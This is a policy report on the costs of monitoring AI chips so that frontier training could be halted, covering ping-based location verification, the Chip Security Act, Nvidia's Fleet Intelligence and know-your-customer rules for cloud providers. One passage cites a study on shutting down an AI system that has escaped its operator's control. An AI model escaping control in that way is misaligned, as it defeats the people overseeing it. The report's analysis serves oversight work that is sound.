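# The Peacetime Costs of Monitoring AI Compute: Compliance Burdens, Customer Privacy and Readiness for a Halt

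## What is standing compute monitoring, and how does it relate to a halt?

Compute monitoring means keeping track of the processors that train and run artificial intelligence (AI) systems: where they are, who uses them and for what. Governments already do a little of it, mostly to enforce limits on chip exports. Some researchers want them to do much more, so that a government could stop the most advanced AI development if it decided to. Standing monitoring runs all the time, whether or not anyone has ordered a halt. A halt is an enforced end to specified activities at the frontier of AI, above all very large training runs.

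### Chips, clusters and the cloud

An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the arithmetic that AI systems need. Many are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were originally designed for video games. Nvidia's H100, one of the most common in mid-2025, cost about $30,000 and drew roughly as much power as an average American home, according to *What Would It Take to Shut Down Global AI Development?*, a page on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book that argues for a worldwide halt.

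Developers train leading models on clusters, which are thousands of chips wired together to share a single job. These clusters sit in data centers, buildings with heavy power supplies and cooling. The largest data centers hold hundreds of thousands of AI chips and use as much electricity as a small city. Many of the firms that use these chips own none and rent time on them from a large cloud provider such as Amazon or Microsoft, or from a "neocloud", a company whose main business is renting out AI chips. An official who knows where every chip is may therefore not know who is using it.

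Training is the stage at which a developer feeds a model large amounts of data and adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until it performs well. For a frontier model this takes months. Running the finished model to answer users is called inference, or serving. According to Barnett (2026) in *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but each copy then runs on only a few. A government can hope to find every training run of that size but has little chance of finding every copy of a finished model, so Barnett would limit training and let existing models keep running unless they are catastrophically dangerous.

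Proposals usually express such limits in two units, which *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defines. FLOP counts the arithmetic operations in a whole training run and roughly indicates how capable the model will be. FLOPS, with a capital S, measures operations per second, the speed of a chip or cluster. The paper's example limits include 10^25 FLOP for a run and 10^20 FLOPS for a cluster. An H100 performs roughly 10^15 operations a second, so a cluster at that limit would contain about 100,000 of them. At full speed, it would reach the limit for a run in 10^25 / 10^20 = 10^5 seconds, or about 28 hours. Real clusters run well below full speed, but a run that keeps 100,000 chips busy for months still goes far past 10^25 FLOP.

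Chips are easier to control than the other main ingredients of AI, data and algorithms, which are easy to copy. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from MIRI's technical governance team, gives four reasons to focus on chips: large numbers of them are detectable, advanced training needs many of them, they are easy to count, and few companies can make them. The Taiwanese firm TSMC fabricates most of the leading chips, and only the Dutch firm ASML makes one of the key machines. A big cluster is also hard to hide. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* estimates that 10,000 chips inside a mountain, running on diesel generators, would need about one tank truck of fuel every day.

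Chips have two weaknesses as a point of control, and both affect the costs of monitoring. The first is that algorithms keep improving, so the same capability takes less hardware each year. Barnett cites estimates of between 3 and 60 times less per year. For a run of the same length, a model that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 33,000 a year from now at the low figure, and fewer than 1,700 at the high one. Any monitoring threshold would have to fall accordingly, and would cover smaller and smaller operators. The second weakness is that AI chips also do other work, such as weather and physics simulation, and most AI work is harmless. Barnett and Scher concede that AI may need more monitoring than other dangerous technologies because its benign and dangerous uses share the same equipment and can be difficult to tell apart.

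### The off switch first, the halt later

Barnett and Scher believe that the current course of AI development will probably end in catastrophe, up to human extinction, and they want a worldwide halt that could last decades. But they accept that the political will for one does not exist, so they mainly ask that humanity "preserve the option to halt". They call this option an off switch, and define it as the technical, legal and institutional infrastructure needed to halt on demand. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the agenda recommends starting with the switch if a halt is not politically feasible now. Malo Bourgon of MIRI made the same case to a Canadian parliamentary committee, where he conceded that "branding is hard", since building an off switch does not mean shutting down all AI development (transcript on openparliament.ca).

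The terms "button" and "kill switch" are a little misleading. *The Law of Stop* (2026) criticizes them, arguing that stopping a technology is mostly a legal and institutional practice. Someone needs the authority to order the stop, rules have to specify what evidence justifies it, and someone has to be accountable if it fails or happens by mistake.

MIRI's off switch also differs from the "kill switch" that American legislators debated in 2026. According to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*, the AI Kill Switch Act would require large developers to keep the ability to disable their own models and to use it when the Department of Homeland Security orders them to. A switch based on compute works through the hardware rather than the developer, so it could also reach a developer that ignores the order or one that the government has never heard of, provided somebody knows where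 the hardware is.

Such knowledge is missing today. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that American officials could not quickly and lawfully cut the power to an AI system that had escaped its operator's control. One obstacle they identify is the difficulty of physically locating the system. They also fault current proposals for focusing on who should decide to stop a system and neglecting how to stop it. In *AI Kill Switches*, Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji (2026) write that a broader shutdown may do more collateral damage. An authority that cannot tell which cluster is causing the problem must either do nothing or shut down many unrelated clusters.

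Only part of the off switch has to operate in ordinary times. For now, Barnett recommends tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated in few places, developing ways to monitor what chips do, collecting information on AI capabilities, and beginning diplomacy. Other measures can wait for the decision to halt: the ban on training above a threshold, the removal of sizable clusters to monitored data centers, the restrictions on research, and the verification by rival states on which the regime would depend.

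Tracking has to start before a halt, because a chip that leaves the records is hard to find again. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026) reports an estimate that smugglers brought more than 450,000 advanced AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, several times the number used to train a frontier model. Barnett also wants the location mechanisms on new chips to be always on, since a mechanism that the owner can disable gives no evidence of where the chip was while it was off.

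For checks on what chips compute, the urgent task is research. Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025), in *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, rated the tracking of chip shipments and the inspection of data centers as technologically ready. They gave their lowest grade, for measures that lack even working prototypes, to monitoring through special hardware features or through software. They gave location tracking by hardware the same grade, but that is now out of date. Avellar (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, includes a method based on signal delays among those that the United States could have in place in about a year. Once a check has been developed, an operator could in principle install the equipment and leave it idle until a halt begins. How much of the off switch must run continuously is therefore partly a matter of choice, and Barnett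 and Scher list which components need to be built well in advance as an open question.

### Four levels of monitoring

The costs depend heavily on how much a government wants to know, and it helps to separate four levels.

| Level | What it establishes | What a halt order would need from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Location | Where the chips are | A list of sites, complete enough that the chips missing from it could not support a large training run |
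| 2. Users | Who owns, rents or controls the use of the chips | The identity of whoever has to stop, and a way to notice if the same customer starts again elsewhere |
| 3. Telemetry | How hard the chips are working, and in what pattern | Signs that a large run has ended, or that one is still going |
| 4. Workload verification | What the chips actually computed | Evidence that the jobs still running are ones the order permits |

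Avellar sorts the tools of export enforcement in nearly the same way, into checks on the location, the user and the use of chips, and notes that they could later serve international AI agreements. The export debate has so far concentrated on location. Rehman (2026) reported in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that Congress was negotiating the Act in November 2026 as part of the annual defense bill. The Act would require some means of detecting whether exported chips have been diverted. The CAIS Action Fund, an advocacy group that backs the bill, stresses that such checks would reveal only a chip's approximate region, and nothing about the models, data or computations on it.

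Monitoring users relies on know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a seller or cloud provider identifies its customers and whoever owns or controls them. Avellar considers enhanced checks effective for screening buyers before export but says they cannot work as ongoing monitoring. Standing monitoring of users would need further measures, such as repeated checks on people who rent compute. Barnett would limit small buyers' direct purchases of chips and steer those buyers towards the cloud. This would make the chips easier to locate by keeping them in a few large buildings, but it would also add cloud customers whom someone has to identify.

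Telemetry is data that hardware reports about its own operation, such as utilization, power draw, temperature and network traffic. Operators need much of this data anyway, and the CAIS Action Fund points out that they already track power and temperature for each GPU. Under monitoring, they would also pass some of it to an outsider or let an outsider measure it. The hope is that a training run leaves a recognizable pattern, with thousands of chips working in step for weeks, so that an inspector could distinguish it from serving models to users without seeing anyone's code.

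Patterns can mislead, though, and a determined operator could try to disguise them. Workload verification goes further by testing whether the jobs a cluster ran match what its operator declared. This would let harmless work continue during a halt. Barnett observes that states which distrust chip monitoring might demand full visibility into every workload or, as a last resort, power the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm it. Powering the chips off would remove the danger of training new models, but also the benefits of serving existing ones. The most intrusive level of peacetime monitoring could therefore do the most to reduce the losses from a halt.

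### Three kinds of cost

The compliance burden of monitoring is the staff time and equipment it requires from chipmakers, cloud providers and data-center operators, plus the computing capacity and business they lose. The exposure of customers' information is a separate harm, and many of those customers have nothing to do with frontier AI. Records of who rents chips and what they do with them can reveal a company's plans or an individual's data. A hospital or a weather service may be in those records simply because it uses the same hardware as an AI developer.

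The economic loss from an actual halt is by far the most dramatic of the three, but it is not a peacetime cost. It includes the value of models that are never trained, losses on investments that assume continued progress, such as the current data-center build-out, and the loss of services if chips are shut off entirely.

The expected loss from a future halt is hard to classify as a cost of monitoring or of the halt itself. If the owner of a data center puts the chance of a halt in a given year at *p* and the loss from it at *L*, the investment carries an expected loss of *p* × *L* before anybody orders a halt. Building an off switch may well raise *p*. Gary Barlet of the security firm Illumio raised a related worry about kill switches for models when he told ITPro, for *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’*, that one could become a source of uncertainty and economic harm if authorities trigger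 it too aggressively or without clear standards. The expected loss belongs with the halt, even though it arrives early, because it would vanish if everyone were sure that no halt would ever come, while the compliance burden and the exposure of customers would remain.

### Which cost is the obstacle?

Barnett says his recommendations would impose "relatively small costs today" but gives no figure. Barnett and Scher add that the ability to stop AI development should be uncontroversial, even among people who see no need to stop it. If both claims are right, it is odd that governments have not already built that ability.

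One explanation is that the compliance burden and the loss of customer privacy are a greater political obstacle to halt readiness than the decision to halt. Firms and their customers would bear these significant burdens from the first day, for a capability that might never be used, so they would resist monitoring whatever they thought about a halt. If so, cheaper and more private monitoring would remove most of the opposition.

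The rival view is that people oppose readiness because they oppose halting. A company or legislator who thinks a halt would be a disaster has every reason to oppose preparing for one, however small the burden of monitoring. Better monitoring technology would then change few minds, and might even increase opposition by making a halt more practical.

MIRI's own writing does not settle which account is right. Barnett and Scher call buy-in from key decision makers the most difficult hurdle to building an off switch, but they leave what those decision makers object to as a question for research. Barnett's list of political risks includes both opposition to monitoring, since states may refuse intrusive inspections, and opposition to restraint itself, since AI companies can be expected to lobby against it. ITPro reported that the Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track an AI Emergency Button Act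 in September 2026, but this is compatible with either account.

The two views predict different behavior. Someone who objects to the expense and loss of privacy from monitoring should object just as strongly when it is used only to catch chip smugglers, and should object less as it becomes cheaper and reveals less. Someone who objects to a halt should tolerate chip tracking for export control but start to oppose it once a halt becomes a real prospect. Both kinds of opponent may exist. A firm that rents chips to model the weather would lose little from a ban on frontier training, but monitoring would still require it to identify itself to its cloud provider. A frontier developer can easily afford the paperwork but could lose its main line of business in a halt.

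## What does it cost to know where AI chips are?

Most of the evidence on this question comes from American efforts to stop chip smuggling, which have a narrower aim than preparing for a halt. Export-control officials want to know that a chip sold to a buyer in Malaysia has not ended up in China. Officials preparing for a halt would want to know which building each chip is in, including chips that never left the United States. But both would rely on the same few methods, so the smuggling debate gives a fair idea of what tracking costs and who objects to it.

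### How a timed signal limits distance

The leading method is ping-based location verification, in which a server times how long a chip takes to answer a message. Someone first has to set up ordinary servers, called landmarks, at known locations near the places where AI chips operate. A landmark sends the chip an unpredictable message and starts a clock. The chip signs the message with a secret key that its manufacturer built in, then returns the signed message. The signature proves which chip replied. Since no signal travels faster than light, the elapsed time limits how far away the chip can be.

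Light covers about 300 km per millisecond in empty space and about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber, according to *AI Compute Governance*, a post on the forum LessWrong. If a signal travels at speed *v* and its round trip takes time *t*, the greatest possible distance is *v* × *t* / 2, because the signal covers that distance twice.

Suppose an operator says that a chip is in Kuala Lumpur, and a landmark in that city gets the chip's reply after 10 milliseconds. Signals travel through fiber at about 200 km per millisecond, so the chip can be at most 200 × 10 / 2 = 1,000 km away. The Chinese island of Hainan is about 1,900 km from Kuala Lumpur and the mainland is farther, so the chip is not in China. Even if a smuggler had built a radio link that carried signals at the full speed of light, the limit would only rise to 1,500 km. A reply after 30 milliseconds would not rule out China, because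 the chip could be up to 3,000 km away, a range that includes much of southern China. The chip could also be close to the landmark, with a congested network delaying its reply.

A chip's owner can delay its response to a ping but cannot make it arrive sooner than the signal's travel time allows, so the response time limits how far away the chip can be. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* points out that deliberate delay would produce a suspiciously wide range of possible locations, perhaps the whole globe, so it does not help a smuggler much. When several landmarks time the same chip, it must lie within the limit set by each, which narrows the area. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 report from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, put the precision of these methods at roughly 10 to 1,000 km, which is often enough to tell countries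 apart but not to find a building. For that, an official also needs a registry of where each chip belongs, and can then use the ping to check whether the registry is plausible.

Satellite positioning is far more precise, to within a few meters in good conditions, but IAPS advised against relying on it. The signals may not reach inside a data center, and equipment costing about $200 can fake them. Methods that use nearby phone masts or wireless routers are also easy to manipulate and would typically require an extra antenna on the chip.

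Pings also have weaknesses. Detours and queues slow ordinary internet traffic below the physical limit, so a system could get a tighter estimate by assuming typical speeds. But IAPS warned that an adversary with private "dark fiber", cable that carries no other traffic, could beat those speeds and make a distant chip look close. The Kuala Lumpur calculation avoids this problem by using the physical limit, but its estimate is looser and more results are inconclusive. Tee and Happel also note in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that someone with physical access to a chip might be able to extract its secret key, so a reply would no longer prove where the chip is. They propose identifying each chip by small physical quirks of its hardware instead. Their method re-identified up to 100% of chips, but only in small-scale tests.

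### Inspections and declared inventories

The traditional alternative is to send a person. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* describes how companies once had employees watch a production run and follow the crates to their destination, which was expensive and open to abuse. An inspector who visits a data center can establish the exact building and can check chips that can't answer a ping because they have no internet connection. But the visit only shows where the chips were on that day, and each further site or repeat visit costs about as much as the last. Smugglers can also deceive inspectors, according to *AI Chip Smuggling*, an analysis by the British research institute BISI.

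A declared inventory, in which the owner lists its chips and their locations, is much cheaper because a competent operator already keeps such a list. However, it relies on the owner to report truthfully, and counts by the manufacturer have not fully solved this problem. In November 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said his company had studied all the deployments of Megaspeed, a customer in Singapore, and "counted every one", according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia as Chinese chip*. By then, American and Singaporean authorities had been investigating Megaspeed for more than a year over suspected diversion of chips, which it denies.

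*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), compares the methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability. CSET judged pings and physical inspections the most feasible. It rated pings as more robust than inventory tools, other forms of geolocation, and inspections by mail or video. It also found pings more cost-effective than physical inspections, increasingly so as companies deploy more chips. CSET prefers a system in which pings generate leads and inspectors follow them up.

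### From under $1 million to a "non-trivial" cost

In 2024, IAPS estimated that a ping system would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. Two years later, CSET concluded that location verification was possible at a "feasible but non-trivial cost". The tone changed because the two reports were describing systems of very different size, not because of hardware prices.

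The cost depends heavily on how many landmark servers the design needs. *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, a September 2025 article in Transformer, cites an IAPS estimate that a global system would need 100 to 500 new servers at roughly $25,000 a year each, or $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year in total. At that price, $1 million would pay for 13 servers for three years and leave almost nothing for software. The 2024 figure therefore best fits a small network, such as one that only has to show that chips are outside a few restricted countries. IAPS treated this as a separate and easier problem than locating a chip anywhere in the world, and used Japan and China as its case study. Transformer took the 2024 figure to cover only the update to the chips' firmware, the low-level software that runs on them. A system could also save money by renting existing servers,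 as researchers did when they demonstrated the method on H100s using Google's cloud.

Even the larger sum is small compared with the price of the chips. If a $12.5 million network covered only 100,000 chips, it would cost $125 per chip per year, or about 0.4% of the $30,000 price of an H100. The same landmarks could serve many more chips, which would lower the cost per chip.

CSET's system includes much more than landmarks. CSET recommends that a single body know the intended location of every chip, even after the chip has changed hands several times, and report any chip that is out of place. This body could be the chip designers, a trusted third party, or the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that enforces export controls. CSET also wants a third party certified by BIS to run the servers, so that nobody with an interest in the result controls the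 measurement. If the system covered a million chips and one in a thousand gave a doubtful reading each month, inspectors would have to explain 1,000 doubtful readings a month. Most would probably be due to changes in network routing or data-center connections, which IAPS lists as innocent reasons for a changed reading. Transformer describes BIS as already extremely short of resources, and the staff needed to resolve false alarms could easily cost more than the servers.

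CSET expects location verification to give investigators leads and make smuggling more expensive, but it also stresses that the mechanisms have "significant shortcomings", which limit their net value and have received too little attention. Some of these shortcomings follow from how pings work. A chip that a smuggler never connects to the internet will not respond. IAPS notes that this silence is suspicious, but it doesn't show where the chip went. Verification can still help an enforcement agency, which benefits from every smuggler it catches. A halt requires more, because the chips missing from the records must be too few to support a large training run.

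### What the Chip Security Act would require

The Chip Security Act would make location verification a legal requirement. When Senator Tom Cotton introduced the bill in May 2025, it covered two categories of advanced chips and systems on the US export control list, 3A090 and 4A090. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, that version would require the chips to have "chip security mechanisms" before export and would require exporters to report credible evidence of diversion, tampering or unauthorized use.

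The bill largely lets companies choose the mechanism. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act*, a brief supporting the bill, lists software, firmware, hardware and on-site inspections as options. Companies would also have to notify the Commerce Department when an exported chip moved or turned up somewhere other than the place named in its license application. The Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem*, which also supports the bill, adds that the Department could require secondary mechanisms if it found them necessary. Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which draws on reporting by MIT Technology Review, says sworn statements from companies would also count. CSET recommends a similar sequence, in which each company first picks its own method and BIS decides after a testing period whether to mandate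 one.

This flexibility makes compliance cheaper but the results less useful. A company that can satisfy the law with a sworn statement or an inventory has little reason to pay for pings unless the Department requires them.

The 2025 bill set a deadline of 180 days after enactment. Critics replied that major changes to a chip's architecture usually take two to three years. James Petrie, a security expert at the Future of Life Institute quoted in Transformer, says Nvidia's documentation shows that its processors already contain the necessary key, so no redesign would be needed. IAPS has estimated that a rollout could take as little as six months, which would still use up the full 180 days.

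In March 2026, the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version of the Chip Security Act that also directs the Commerce Department to study further safeguards against misuse and theft, as Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports. By December, congressional leaders had agreed to attach the Act to the annual defense bill. Eastland reported on December 4 in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales to* that the Act was set to make the Department require "a location tracking or inventory monitoring mechanism" for advanced AI chips sent abroad. At that point, Congress had not yet passed the defense bill or released the final text, so the deadlines and definitions could differ from those of 2025. Eastland's sources said the changes were minimal.

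### Chips that never leave the country

Because the Act covers exports, the government would learn nothing from it about the chips in American data centers, where much of the frontier development that a halt would target takes place. The nearest precedent for tracking those chips is President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required owners to report clusters with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules to make the reports regular, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Department had issued a final rule.

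The paperwork for such a report is unlikely to burden the companies that would have to file it. A cluster at the threshold contains about 100,000 H100s, which would cost about $3 billion at $30,000 each, and an owner with that much money at stake knows how many chips it has and where they are. The proposal would have applied to only a handful of very large operators. However, a declared inventory is hard to trust without some check, and an owner could avoid reporting by building several clusters just below the threshold. IAPS suggested that pings could help here too, by revealing large concentrations of active chips in a region, declared or not, but this works only if the chips respond to the pings. Lowering the threshold would cover smaller clusters, but it would also extend the reporting burden to firms with much smaller compliance departments.

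### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

While Congress debated the Act, Nvidia built Fleet Intelligence, a tool that can do much of what the Act would require. Nvidia presented it in December 2025 as a way for data-center operators to manage their chips. The customer installs an open-source program on its servers, which reads data about the chips and sends it to a cloud service that Nvidia runs. According to Jacobs, in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, the program cannot switch a chip off or change how it behaves.

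Fleet Intelligence appears to locate chips by timing signals. An Nvidia official said during the tool's development that it would estimate a chip's position from communication delays with Nvidia's servers, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách* (2026), citing The Register, adds that the system signs the measurements, including network delay, with a digital certificate built into each chip during manufacture. Nvidia confirmed to Reuters that the tool could show which country a chip was in, but did not say whether it would work against smuggling.

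The tool supports the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), only the last two have cryptographic attestation, which confirms that a chip is genuine and that nobody has altered its configuration. The H100, one of the most common AI chips, is a Hopper chip and so gets a weaker check, although researchers have shown that attested pings can work on it.

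Fleet Intelligence was voluntary at first. Jacobs observed that this made it a poor defense against smuggling, because operators with something to hide could decline to install it. In November 2026, Tom's Hardware reported that Nvidia had begun requiring Southeast Asian cloud providers to use the tool if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to its chips. On November 30, Nvidia announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use it to verify the identity and location of their chips when BIS audits them. The company also said it would keep inspecting customers' sites after delivery.

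Nvidia has not said when the requirement begins, which generations of chips it covers or what happens to a provider that refuses, according to Infobae's *Nvidia exigirá a las nubes de IA fuera de Estados Unidos verificar* (2026). The company also has not explained how it will verify location during an audit. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes the requirement as applying to only some overseas providers. Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-center GPUs, but the estimate of chips smuggled into China in 2024 and 2025 alone is more than four times as large. The number of GPUs covered is also little evidence of how well the tool detects smuggling, because the operators who signed up while it was voluntary were presumably those with the least to hide.

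The direct expense looks modest for an honest provider, which has to install and maintain an agent but may already want the same data to manage its own equipment. Moran (2026) reports in *Nvidia to introduce stricter national security and export control programs* that shares in IREN and Nebius, two providers that the rule could affect, rose about 9% after the announcement. Share prices move for many reasons, so this is weak evidence that the burden is small, but the rise would be surprising if investors expected tracking to drive customers away.

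For governments, however, Nvidia has a conflict of interest. It makes and sells the chips, runs the servers that time the signals, and would suffer if the results showed large-scale diversion. CSET wants an independent body to operate the system to avoid this kind of conflict.

### What the industry objects to

The semiconductor industry has opposed mandatory tracking, arguing that it may not work, costs too much and would lose the industry foreign customers. In a July 2025 letter to the House Foreign Affairs Committee, the Semiconductor Industry Association, whose members include Nvidia, joined TechNet and other industry groups in calling the tracking requirements "burdensome" and warning that they could "come at too great a cost and without achieving its stated goals". In March 2026, the association opposed the bill again, describing its requirements as new, untested and possibly unworkable.

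The claim that tracking may not work now looks weak, at least for owners who cooperate. Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling* reported in 2025 that Google already tracked the location of its own AI chips for security purposes, according to two people with direct knowledge of its operations. Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat who co-sponsored the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately assured him that the company could meet the requirements. His account calls for some caution because he supports the bill, he says Nvidia never put anything in writing, and Nvidia did not respond to requests for comment. But the November 30 announcement supports him, since a company is unlikely to require its customers to use a tool that it believes cannot work. CSET's reservations do give the industry some support on whether the tool would work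 against a determined smuggler.

Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available in May 2026 but did not require it of foreign neoclouds until November 30, the day before Huang was due to answer lawmakers' questions behind closed doors. By then, according to Infobae, reports of his relationship with a Megaspeed executive had revived the debate over smuggling. The technology may have improved a little in those six months, but the political pressure on Nvidia had grown far more, which suggests that the pressure prompted the requirement.

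Lost foreign sales are a more serious concern because they could easily cost more than the tracking itself. Transformer reported that Nvidia's main worry was losing the trust of overseas customers, who might think a tracked chip has a back door. China's cybersecurity regulator has already questioned the company about this. If buyers turned to rivals such as Huawei, the United States would lose the revenue and the ability to track those buyers' chips. According to Eastland, Nvidia earned $2.4 billion from sales of less advanced chips to China in the three months to October 2026. Losing 1% of foreign sales on that scale would cost $24 million in a quarter, about twice the annual cost of the largest landmark network.

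Supporters answer that tracking would increase exports. The CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act* argues that without tracking, BIS has to choose between broad restrictions, which push buyers towards Chinese chips, and looser ones, which allow more smuggling. With tracking, BIS could approve more sales. IAPS made a similar argument in 2024. Tracking could plausibly increase sales to some buyers and reduce sales to others. A neocloud that might otherwise be refused a license benefits if it can prove where its chips are, but a tool that reports to an American company probably won't reassure a foreign ministry that distrusts American hardware. No mandatory system has been in place long enough to show which effect is larger.

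The Act would not require kill switches, according to a passage that the CAIS Action Fund quotes from the bill. This should reassure some of these customers, but a later law could go further. Foster plans to introduce a stricter bill in 2027 that would require a license to operate advanced processors, and each processor would have to verify its license before it could connect. Customers therefore have some reason to worry that tracking will lead to control. This part of the burden depends on what buyers think a government will do next, so cheaper servers would not reduce it.

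A further objection would apply even if tracking were free and nobody refused to buy tracked chips. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* argues that a chip's location means little without its context. A ping would show the same location whether a GPU in Singapore was running ordinary cloud services for an American company or was part of a training cluster controlled by an intermediary with ties to China.

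## What does it cost to know who rents AI chips?

To find out who is using the chips at a known location, someone has to check the data center's customers. Banks have run such know-your-customer (KYC) checks for decades. Since November 19, 2026, American export rules have also required them of companies that sell AI chips to foreign data centers and, in practice, of the data centers themselves.

### What a check involves

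A provider first checks that the customer is who it claims to be. For a company, this means looking up its registration, verifying its address, confirming that the person signing the contract is authorized to do so, and comparing its name with government lists of restricted parties. Most providers already do some of this to make sure they get paid.

Finding the beneficial owners, the people or companies that ultimately own or control the customer, usually takes longer. A startup in Singapore might belong to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which belongs to two investment funds, one with a Chinese parent. An analyst needs documents for every layer, and some jurisdictions do not publish them. Control can be harder to establish than ownership, since an investor with a small stake may have a veto over the company's decisions. The new export rule appears to cover both ownership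 and control, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight.

Resellers complicate the work further, because a provider may rent 1,000 chips to a broker, which rents them on to companies the provider has never heard of. The provider can trust the broker's checks, demand copies of them, or forbid resale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), another law firm's guide, recommends contracts that ban resale to restricted countries and let the provider audit, suspend or drop a customer. It also advises providers to obtain a statement of how each customer will use the chips, including any model training, and to keep a running total of the compute each group of related customers receives.

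Little of this work ends when the customer signs.

| Step | Work at the start | Work that recurs |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Confirm that the customer exists and screen its name | Screen again when the lists of restricted parties change |
| Beneficial ownership | Trace the owners and anyone else in control | Repeat after a sale, a restructuring or a large new investment |
| Resellers | Agree limits on resale and review the reseller's own checks | Audit the reseller and ask about its new customers |
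| Use | Obtain a statement of purpose | Ask again when the customer adds capacity or changes its plans |
| Volume | Set up a count of chips by customer group | Update the count whenever a contract changes |
| Records and reports | Build a filing system | Keep files current, produce them on request and file reports on time |

The cost per customer depends mostly on staff time. If the initial check takes 40 hours at $100 an hour and re-checks take another 40 hours a year, the provider would spend $4,000 at the start and $4,000 in each later year. These figures are illustrative, and checking a simple customer would take far less time.

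The burden of a $4,000 check depends on how much the customer rents. A cluster of 758 H100s costs about $23 million at $30,000 per chip, or $4.5 million a year spread over five years, and the check adds less than 0.1% to that annual cost. The chips in a single eight-H100 server cost $48,000 a year on the same basis, so the check adds about 8%. The threshold at which a KYC duty begins therefore matters more than the details of the procedure.

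### The 2024 proposal for American clouds

The US government's first attempt at such a duty had a very low threshold. In January 2024, the Commerce Department proposed that American providers of cloud infrastructure verify the identity of their foreign customers, make their foreign resellers do the same, and certify their procedures to the Department every year. Providers would also have had to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with malicious cyber activity. The identity checks applied to all cloud infrastructure, from an ordinary web server to thousands of GPUs. Providers would have had to ask all their customers for information to find out which ones were foreign.

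The Department counted about 25 core providers and up to almost 2,000 resellers. The total cost depends heavily on how many resellers would need their own compliance program. If a program cost $100,000 a year, for example, 25 providers would spend a total of $2.5 million a year, while 2,000 resellers would spend $200 million. The large providers already had lawyers, identity software and staff who handle abuse complaints, but a reseller with ten employees might have had none of these.

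The Internet Infrastructure Coalition, a trade group for hosting and cloud companies, and the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, objected to the proposal. Between them, they complained about its cost, its effect on small firms and the customers that American providers would lose.

The first two complaints were reasonable for a rule of that breadth. Compliance has fixed costs, such as writing a procedure and training staff, which a small firm must recover from fewer customers. A provider that rents out servers for $10 a month cannot afford to spend an hour checking each tenant. But these complaints would be much weaker against a rule that applied only to large AI clusters, because few small hosting companies rent those out.

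The worry about lost customers would remain even at a higher threshold. The proposal applied to American providers but not their foreign competitors, so a German company that didn't want to hand over its documents could have moved to a European cloud, perhaps one running the same Nvidia chips. The United States would then have lost the revenue and learned nothing about the customer. Some customers might have left because of privacy concerns as well as paperwork.

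The Department had not made the rule final when President Biden left office in January 2025. President Trump then revoked the 2023 order that called for the reports on AI training. The identity checks were based on an older order, which Trump had signed in January 2021.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The next attempt used export controls. American rules already barred companies headquartered in China from buying the most advanced AI chips, but many seemed able to rent the same chips in other countries. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes how Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of AI chips while demand in China fell.

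The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) targets this practice. It is an interim final rule, which means it takes effect before the agency collects comments, in this case until January 19, 2027. The rule requires a license to send advanced AI chips to any foreign data center if the sender knows that the data center provides, or will provide, a large amount of computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in a restricted country. The restricted countries are Macau and about two dozen countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

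"Large" means more than 12 million in aggregate total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips in a group. The threshold is therefore 12,000,000 / 15,832, or just under 758 H100s, which would fit in 95 servers of eight chips each.

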